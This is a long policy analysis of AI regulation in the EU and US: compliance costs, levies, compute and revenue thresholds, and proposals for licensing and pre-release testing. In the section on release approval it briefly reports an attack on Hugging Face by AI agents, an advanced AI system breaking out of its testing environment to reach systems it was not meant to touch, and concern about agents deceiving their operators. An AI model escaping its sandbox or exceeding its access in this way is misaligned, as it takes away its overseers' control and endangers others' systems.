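Illinois auditors will face the same difficulty with vague frameworks and will have even less to compare them with. Supporters of early audits can fairly reply that standards tend to develop from practice. Financial auditors worked for decades before they had detailed common rules, and each published report gives the next auditor something to compare. That argument depends on publication, which Illinois and the Digital Services Act require but the White House Accord does not.

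## Who pays, and how do the burdens vary with a developer's size?

Developers pay most of the costs. They pay assessors' fees and the cost of their own tests, records and staff, and New York and Illinois will also charge them a levy to cover the officials who run the states' laws. The EU reduces some of these costs for smaller companies, while the US states exempt smaller companies from the most expensive duties.

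| Developer | Assessor's fee | Regulator's levy | Its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool, EU | None | None | Risk management, documentation, quality management |
| Face recognition without full standards, EU | Notified body's fee | None | The same |
| Foundation model above 10^25 operations, EU | Outside evaluators, if they charge | None | Evaluations, Model Report, documentation |
| Large frontier developer, California | None required | None | Safety framework, transparency reports |
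| Large frontier developer, New York | None required | Share of the state's costs | The same |
| Large frontier developer, Illinois | Annual auditor from 2028 | Share of the state's costs | The same |

### What assessors charge

Notified bodies set their own prices. The EU's regulation on medical devices requires them to publish their standard fees. These are usually hourly or daily rates, so a manufacturer can compare the rates but not the number of hours each body will bill. The AI Act has no such rule, so the company with the stadium face-recognition system would have to ask each body for a quote.

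Suppose an assessment body quotes €80,000 for 40 days' work at €2,000 a day (the figures are invented). A small company can cite the European Commission's *Article 62*, under which assessment fees must take account of small companies' needs and be reduced "proportionately to their size, market size and other relevant indicators".

Taken literally, Article 62 would make fees proportional to a company's size, which can't work. If a company with 200 staff pays €80,000, one with ten staff would pay €4,000, which covers two days of a 40-day assessment. The article probably means a reasonable discount, but it sets no percentage, and nobody reimburses the assessor, who has to absorb the discount or recover it from larger clients. A notified body with a long queue therefore has a reason to serve larger clients first, and Article 62 does not oblige it to accept anyone.

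According to a recital of the original Act (European Union, 2024), the Commission should regularly review small companies' certification costs, such as translation, and work with member states to lower them.

When the Commission is responsible for the assessment, the developer still pays the notified body directly. Article 75(1e) also mentions fees that fall on the developer, which may be this same payment or a separate charge by the Commission.

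The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its supervision, including staff time, from developers of the AI systems it oversees, but only if they fail to comply with the rules.

### Relief for smaller companies in the EU

The amended Act has two classes of smaller company, with limits taken from two Commission recommendations. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) include micro companies, while small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the SME limits. To qualify, a company must be below the staff limit and within at least one of the two financial limits.

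| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

These limits suit ordinary manufacturers better than AI laboratories. A laboratory with 200 staff, €2 billion of venture capital in the bank and no sales counts as a medium-sized company because its turnover is below €50 million. It could lose that status if a large corporation owned a quarter or more of it, because the recommendation would then also count part of the owner's staff and turnover.

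Before the AI Omnibus, small mid-caps got no relief, and only micro companies could use simplified quality management. The European Parliament and Council extended some of the SME relief to small mid-caps. They explain that these companies grow faster than SMEs but have similar trouble with paperwork, and that a company shouldn't face the full rules as soon as it outgrows the SME limits. In Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act, however, the fee reductions in Article 62 still mention only SMEs.

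| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Lower assessment fees (Article 62) | Yes | No |
| Simplified technical documentation (Article 11) | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to size (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified quality management (Article 63) | Yes, if independent of other companies | No |
| Lower maximum fines (Article 99) | Yes | Yes, except for prohibited practices |

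SMEs also get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it, according to a guide by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The work saved by the simplified procedures depends on two documents the Commission has to write: a short form for the technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and guidelines on quality management. Neither procedure removes a safety requirement. A five-person company that sells a CV-screening tool must still manage risks, examine its training data, provide for human oversight and report serious incidents.

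The relief on fines is easier to measure. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For the two smaller classes, the lower amount is the maximum, so a company with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000.

The AI Omnibus raised the company size at which the maximum fine jumps. Previously, when a company outgrew the SME limits with a turnover of €51 million, its maximum rose from about €1.5 million to €15 million. That company's maximum now stays at about €1.5 million, and the jump comes when a company outgrows the small mid-cap limits. At a turnover of €151 million, for example, the maximum rises from about €4.5 million to €15 million.

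Small developers of foundation models get no lower cap on fines. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of any size up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. It must keep each fine proportionate, but a laboratory with no sales could in principle owe €15 million.

### The levies in New York and Illinois

New York State's *Large frontier developer disclosure* section requires large frontier developers to file a statement and to pay "pro rata", or proportional, shares of the cost of administering the law. Illinois copies the payment requirement. Neither text specifies what the shares are proportional to.

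New York's new AI office, DIGIT, can decide the basis of the levy itself because it has the power to make rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But it has little time to do so. Registration is already open and developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office made its first full-time hire only in September, Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

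The choice matters most to the smallest developers on the list. Suppose a state's office costs $5 million a year and five developers share the bill. All figures here are invented, including those for Calder, the developer with the weak safety framework.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| B | $60 billion | $1 million | $1.5 million |
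| C | $30 billion | $1 million | $750,000 |
| D | $8 billion | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Calder | $2 billion | $1 million | $50,000 |

With equal shares, Calder pays 0.05% of its revenue, 50 times developer A's rate. If the state divides the bill in proportion to revenue, every developer pays 0.0025%.

Splitting the regulator's costs equally is fair if each developer takes up about the same amount of officials' time. Charging by revenue better reflects what each developer can afford, but one that earns most of its money from advertising could then pay half the bill for an office that doesn't regulate advertising. The state could also charge for the hours its officials spend on each developer, though developers might then hesitate to ask them questions.

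Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms pay a similar levy to cover the Commission's supervision costs. The fee is roughly proportional to a platform's number of users and capped at 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A state that copied this cap would exempt any frontier developer that was losing money, however large it was. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in individual decisions instead of in general rules. A state that devised a formula each time it charged a developer would risk a lawsuit too.

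Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the agency estimates each year's costs in advance and adds any deficit from earlier years. If the office in the example cost $5.5 million instead of $5 million, the extra $500,000 would be added to the next year's fees. Under equal shares, a sixth developer that arrived in the second year would pay about $83,000 of that, even though it owed the state nothing in the first year. The bill makes fees non-refundable unless otherwise indicated, and provides for carrying deficits forward but not surpluses.

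Developers have a weak incentive to pay on time. The penalty of $1,000 a day applies to missing or false filings, while a late payer owes "an amount equal to the assessments owed". That could mean only the original debt, in which case paying late costs nothing extra, or an additional charge that doubles the bill. In both states, though, a large developer is barred from operating a frontier model until it has paid.

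### Training compute or revenue?

The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, while the states combine a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in revenue. The two approaches cover different developers, and each misses some.

| Invented developer | Compute for its largest model | Revenue | Heavier EU duties? | "Large" under state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
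| Rich company, efficient model | 8 × 10^25 | $50 billion | Yes | No |
| Rich company, very efficient model | 6 × 10^24 | $50 billion | Only if the Commission designates the model | No |
| Small company, powerful model | 3 × 10^26 | $200 million | Yes | No |
| Open-weight laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $5 million | Yes | No |

The last row shows the most serious gap in the state laws. An open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is released, yet the laboratory in that row only has to publish the basic transparency report, and faces no civil penalty if it doesn't.

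Revenue is also a poor measure of a developer's resources in this industry. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing is not a large frontier developer. The states do add the revenue of affiliates, which stops a rich company from avoiding the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But companies are affiliates only if there is common control, so the revenue of a technology giant with a large minority stake in a laboratory may not count.

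National Law Review reports that New York's act, as originally signed, used thresholds based on a third measure, the cost of the computing power used in training, and that legislators agreed to replace them with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's analysis of the earlier version, argued that the act would reach only the largest developers and that companies were unlikely to trigger it by accident.

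Falling prices would have narrowed it further. The original act generally counted a model as a frontier model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip and an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

chip-hours = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million

cost = 69 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

If the price of computing halved, the same training run would cost about $69 million and the law would no longer cover it, although the model would be just as powerful. A threshold measured in operations avoids this problem, and cheaper chips let more companies reach it.

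Better training methods weaken the compute threshold. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, or between 17 and 47 months across the range. A developer could then match today's frontier models while staying well below the state laws' compute threshold. The data behind the estimate end in 2023, but there is little sign that progress has slowed since.

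Whether this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to track the most capable models of the day, 10^26 may even become too low, because leading developers keep using more compute. But if it is meant to catch any model that could help someone make a pathogen, a fixed threshold will miss more of these models each year, because they are getting cheaper to train and are no less dangerous.

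The EU is better placed than California to adapt its thresholds. The Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, and a smaller model's reach can be a reason to designate it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. California's $500 million threshold doesn't rise with inflation, so more companies will pass it over time, whatever they build.

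### Estimates of the cost of compliance

The best-known cost estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act. It put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the development cost. The underlying study listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated the hours they would take and multiplied those hours by a wage.

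That method works for routine paperwork, but it depends on knowing the tasks, and in 2021 no standards defined them. The figures also left out most of the cost of quality management. The same study estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used these figures to argue in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for a high-risk system, enough to cut its profits by 40%. The €400,000 is roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance (€330,000 + €71,400).

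The original research team objected that a company sets up a quality system once, not for every product, and that many companies already have one. Both points are right, but they apply least to a young software company with one product and no quality system.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They were made before the Act had any rules on foundation models, before EN 18286 defined what a quality system for AI should contain, and before the AI Omnibus extended simplified quality management to all independent SMEs. For a new estimate, researchers could time real companies as they follow the standard, which the 2021 researchers could not do.

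For frontier developers, an invented budget can at least illustrate the proportions. Suppose Calder spends $8 million a year on 20 compliance staff, $3 million on its Illinois auditor and $1 million on a levy. The $12 million total is 0.6% of its revenue and about 9% of the cost of the $139 million training run. For a developer with revenue just over $500 million, the same spending would be about 2.4% of revenue.

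### Do fixed costs favour the largest companies?

Critics of regulation often argue that compliance costs protect the companies that can best afford them. A risk-management process costs nearly as much for one product as for ten, so the smallest developer pays the most per sale. Burnat and Davidson (2026) mention this possibility in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, citing earlier work, but their paper is a theoretical model and does not measure it.

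The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, offers some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Websites cut their use of these suppliers by about 15% for EU visitors and were more likely to drop smaller ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of the year. The small suppliers lost business because their customers preferred larger ones. A bank choosing a credit-scoring tool might have the same preference, and discounts on assessment fees would not remove that risk for small developers.

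Supporters of the frontier laws reply that the thresholds exempt nearly everyone, which is convincing for the state laws. A start-up that builds on someone else's model doesn't have to pay a levy or hire an auditor, and a company with the money for a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford a compliance team. If the state laws affect competition at all, they slightly favour developers below $500 million in revenue, who can release an equally powerful model without most of the compliance costs.

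The reply is much weaker for the EU's high-risk rules, which have no minimum size. Two people who sell a hiring tool have the same basic duties as a multinational, and the only relief they get is a shorter form, a simpler quality system and a lower maximum fine. But most small companies that sell hiring tools will pay no assessor and no levy, because these tools need only internal control. The objection about fixed costs is strongest for small biometrics companies, which may need a notified body as well as a quality system and must rely on a discount of unknown size.

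Exemptions also put the public at greater risk of harm. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a developer meets whatever requirement its customers can see and then decides how much to spend on preventing harm. Customers who can't easily switch to another supplier monitor the product less, so the developer spends less. In a worked example with assumed values, the chance of harm is 37% when switching is hard and nobody audits the developer, 27% when switching is easy, and zero when switching is easy and an independent audit is added. The exact numbers mean little, but the argument applies to small developers as well as large ones. A small company can also have locked-in customers, for example if its hiring tool is built into a thousand employers' software.

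To reduce the burden on small companies without leaving their products unchecked, legislators could fund the checks. A public fund could cover part of a small biometrics company's assessment, so the notified body would still earn its full fee and have no reason to put the company at the back of the queue. The states could likewise require an outside test of any open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and add the cost of testing low-revenue developers' models to the levy on large developers. In the invented example, a $500,000 test would add $100,000 to each of the five equal shares, or $5,000 to Calder's bill if the state divided the levy by revenue.

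## Should release depend on official approval?

No US law makes the release of an AI model depend on official approval, though several bills would move toward such a requirement. China already requires clearance before a public chatbot can launch. The case for approval is strongest for open models, because nobody can take back downloaded weights. The main difficulty is deciding what tests a model would have to pass, since regulators have nothing like the measurements they use for medicines and aircraft.

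### From disclosure to a licence

Disclosure is the mildest option, and California soon showed its limits. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, met SB 53's threshold for a report to the state. Much of what the public knows about these incidents therefore comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. Illinois will add an annual audit in 2028, but an auditor's criticism can't delay a release.

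Compulsory testing would go further. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release. Fines for failing to do so would start at $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by the dangerous tasks it can do, or could do after modification. This definition could cover an efficient model below the states' compute threshold, but a developer might not know its model was covered until somebody had tested it.

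If the NSA found a danger, its director could only share guidance with the developer. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Warner has promised to keep pushing the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

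A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make release conditional on complying with a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Taking part in a test is a weaker condition than passing one. The bill went to committee in September 2025, and its sponsors were still pressing for a vote a year later, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

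Testing without a veto also depends heavily on the tester's resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Such a rule would do little unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release, which it probably doesn't have on $10 million a year.

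Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that combines several of these options. NIST would set standards, government and private groups would test models continuously, and auditors would confirm compliance. An aide suggested that officials should test whether models help users with weapons, while private testers might be better at judging whether agents deceive their operators. The framework has no legislative text and leaves enforcement undecided, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

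### Who could stop a model?

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would add an emergency power to audits and registration. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. Together, they could stop a model for about four and a half months before the Secretary needed a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

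The bill has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors have the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind.

A separate group of senators has discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan reports that Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks and had not settled how much power the government would have. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Six companies signed the voluntary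 White House Accord that day.

California may act sooner. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. The bill would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

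Under these emergency powers, a model can be released unless officials block it, whereas a licensing requirement would keep it unreleased until they approve it. An understaffed office would therefore let dangerous models through if it only had a power to block, and hold up harmless ones if every model needed a licence.

OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but politics in Washington have since turned against regulation. The most restrictive current proposals are in California, and some would apply well before release. SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, would let the state limit developers' computing power for frontier research and delay their internal use of models that automate AI research. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

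| Option | Example | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | In force |
| Outside audit | Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| Compulsory testing without a veto | Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | Introduced, not passed |
| Power to block or suspend | FRONTIER Act | In a House committee |
| | Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Talks stalled in September; no text published |
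| | California's AB 1 | Introduced on 7 December |
| Clearance before release | China's filing for generative AI | In force |
| Limits on research and internal use | California's SB 27 | Introduced on 7 December |

A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, when all the unfinished federal bills lapse. Their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Harm that nobody can undo

If a hiring tool discriminates, an authority can withdraw it and a court can order compensation for the applicants. Neither remedy would be much use after a model had helped someone start an epidemic. Supporters of approval argue that models must be checked before release when the harm would be so large and permanent. Opponents can answer that few models could cause anything close to such harm, and that a general licence would delay every model. That is a good reason to set a high threshold for approval, but not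 to release the few models above it without a check.

The argument for requiring approval before release is strongest for open models, because an emergency order can't reach copies people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its transparency report when it releases a model, so the Secretary might first learn that an open model is dangerous on the day people start downloading it.

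The act's size limits make this worse. A developer must hire an auditor only if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The open-weight laboratory with $5 million in revenue, which was exempt from most duties under the state laws, would be exempt from the audit too. AB 1 would instead apply its strongest duties to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. At the price of computing assumed earlier, the laboratory's training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $278 million, so those duties would apply to the laboratory if it paid for the run within a year.

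Developers of open models reply that anyone can study and repair these models, and that people who defend computer networks need good models as much as attackers do. They can also point out that blocking a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already free to download. This last reply is persuasive when such a model exists. A tester could check this before release by comparing the new model with the best open one on the same dangerous tasks, and could allow the release if the difference was small.

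Competition gives developers another reason to release too early. Suppose three companies would each like two more months of testing, but the first to release will win most of the customers. Each may skip the testing because it expects the others to do so. A rule that makes all three wait removes the advantage of going first. Several published safety frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors, which suggests that the pressure is real. Newsweek reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the public that industry standards "aren't enough on their own".

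A law could require a minimum period of outside testing for every covered model, which would relieve the same pressure without giving officials a veto. Such a rule would be easier to administer than a licence, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model after testers found a serious problem.

### What medicines and aircraft regulators can measure

Supporters of licensing often point out that nobody may sell a new medicine or fly passengers in a new airliner without official approval. Both approval systems work partly because regulators know what to measure.

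A medicine has a stated use, a dose and a group of patients. Researchers can test it by giving it to some patients at random, giving the others a placebo or an existing treatment, and counting how many in each group recover or die. The tablets on sale contain the same molecule as those in the trial. A foundation model has no fixed purpose or amount of use, and its developer may change it a month later. Attackers also look for ways to make a model harm thousands of strangers, which patients don't do with tablets.

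Even with these advantages, medicines regulators miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the US in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes. Regulators accept some risk of this kind because withdrawing a drug stops further harm, whereas withdrawing an open model would not.

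Aircraft regulators face a problem closer to that of AI, because they care about very rare disasters. The usual target for a failure that would destroy an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can establish that by flying:

flight hours needed = 3 ÷ 10^-9 = 3 billion

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Engineers therefore work out the figure from the parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, then:

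chance that both fail in the same hour = 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

This is well within the target. The method relies on decades of data about how parts fail, and it assumes that they fail independently. The 737 MAX's flight-control program relied on readings from one sensor, so the aircraft lacked the protection that a second would have given.

An AI developer might try the same calculation with two safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, and the model wrongly answers 1% of them. If these errors were independent, only 1 dangerous request in 10,000 would succeed. But the wording that fools one safeguard may well fool the other. With a correlation of 0.44, the value from the experiment with AI judges, the formula for two reviewers gives:

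chance that both fail = 0.01² + 0.44 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0045

That is about 1 in 220, or 45 times as often. Nobody has data on the correlations between safeguards comparable to what aircraft engineers have on sensors, and an attacker can try to increase those correlations.

The FRONTIER Act borrows its standard from the way regulators judge medicines. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe that people fear would cost $1 trillion:

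break-even probability = $2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.2%, or 1 in 500

An assessor would have to say whether the chance of catastrophe was above or below 1 in 500. No outside test can determine this today, and two careful experts' estimates could differ by a factor of 100.

This is the most serious objection to a licence. Supporters can reply that approval need not depend on one number. A regulator could refuse a model if skilled attackers got past its safeguards within a day, if its weights were easy to steal, or if its developer had no good explanation for a worrying result. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to write down such explanations. These requirements would stop careless releases, but in the most important case, a careful developer with a very capable model, the regulator would still be guessing.

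### Delay, capture and rivals abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. Anthropic assessed four new models for weapons risks between June and November 2026. A ten-month review would have delayed the release of the first model until long after its successors were ready.

Delay can cost money, and it can also reduce safety when the model would help defenders find and fix software flaws. A regulator could limit this harm by letting selected defenders use the model during the review, as the federal framework does with "trusted partners". It could also work to a fixed deadline. But any deadline needs a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. If the rule lets the model go on sale, the developer has a reason to answer the regulator's questions slowly.

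Critics also fear that licensing would protect the companies that already have a licence. A newcomer would have to pay for lawyers and tests before it earned anything, and the officials judging it would probably have learned their jobs from the established developers. Mowshowitz answers that the meaningful restrictions in the two California bills apply only to frontier laboratories, so they put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

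That is a good answer to the claim that large companies would gain directly, but it does less to address the worry about officials. FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request without any change in the law. A regulator that depends on three or four companies for its data, and whose staff depend on them for future jobs, could become just as accommodating. Restricting staff moves between the regulator and the companies would help, as would publishing the reasons for each approval.

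Opponents also warn that if a country makes its developers wait for approval, foreign rivals will overtake it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump wrote in a post that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, according to Solender. But Chinese officials must approve public chatbots before launch, and hundreds of services have been through the procedure.

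The comparison has limits, because an American licence that covered weapons and hacking rather than mainly political content might well take longer. It could apply to foreign companies that sell in the US, but it could not stop Americans from downloading open models published elsewhere. If those models were nearly as capable as American ones, the licence would mainly delay domestic developers. If they were a year behind, it would allow about a year to prepare defences.

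### Models that never leave the company

A check at release cannot prevent harm that a model does before then. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch", according to a press release from Representative Lori Trahan's office. A licence for public release would not have prevented this, and it would not cover the stronger model that Calder, the invented developer, used only internally.

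Internal use also matters because developers use their best models to improve the next ones. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both California bills, thinks that "full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027", meaning that AI would develop better AI without people directing the work. A company could then develop several generations of models between two public releases. Requiring approval only for release might encourage the company to keep its strongest model for internal use.

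The newer bills try to regulate what developers do before release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can cover development and internal use, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. AB 1 requires a risk assessment before internal use begins. SB 27 would go much further by requiring developers to report every month how they divided their computing power among risk reduction, research and customers. An outsider would verify the figures, and the state could require a minimum share for risk reduction.

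Mowshowitz supports both bills, but he thinks SB 27 could seriously slow progress and admits that a year ago he would have feared officials carrying it out badly or too aggressively. The state would need to know how fast is too fast, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

Internal use also has a less clear starting point than a product release. Engineers try out a model many times while training it. Requiring approval for each trial would almost stop research, but approval of only the finished model might come after the riskiest experiments. A workable rule could apply when a developer first lets a model act on its own with access to the internet or to the company's code. Officials would still depend on someone inside the company to tell them this had happened, which is a strong argument for AB 1's resident evaluators.

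### Licensed private verifiers

Under some proposals, the government sets the standard and private firms check whether developers meet it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this "regulatory markets" and developed the idea in papers from 2019 and 2023. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a limit on how often a model helps with an attack. It then licenses private regulators, and each developer must hire one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the outcomes, while the government checks their results and can revoke their licences. Hadfield and Clark argue that private firms can hire experts and change their methods faster than a public agency.

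California has made part of this idea law. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and a bill that sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years to use such a verifier. A federal official would license the verifiers, which could see a developer's unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

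The main objection is that developers would choose the laxest verifier. Very few companies would exceed the FRONTIER Act's limits for compulsory verification, so losing one client could cost a verifier a third or half of its income. A verifier that sent a client's model to the Secretary would risk that income.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw the licences of verifiers that perform badly. That can work where harm is frequent enough to count. If one verifier's clients suffer ten data thefts a year and another's suffer two, officials can see which verifier is better. Catastrophes are too rare for officials to compare verifiers this way, since a careless verifier whose clients have been lucky has the same record as a careful one.

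In a 2023 theoretical model, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han suggest paying verifiers by default and withholding payment when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Paying them only when they catch it could work badly, because developers would learn to adjust their conduct to how hard the verifiers looked. Officials could apply the first rule only if they rechecked some of the verifiers' work themselves, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

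The state could also assign the verifiers, as AB 1 would do with its evaluators. This would remove verifiers' incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that was supposed to improve their methods. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private market is worth building from nothing for only about five frontier developers, since government assessors could be faster and more independent.
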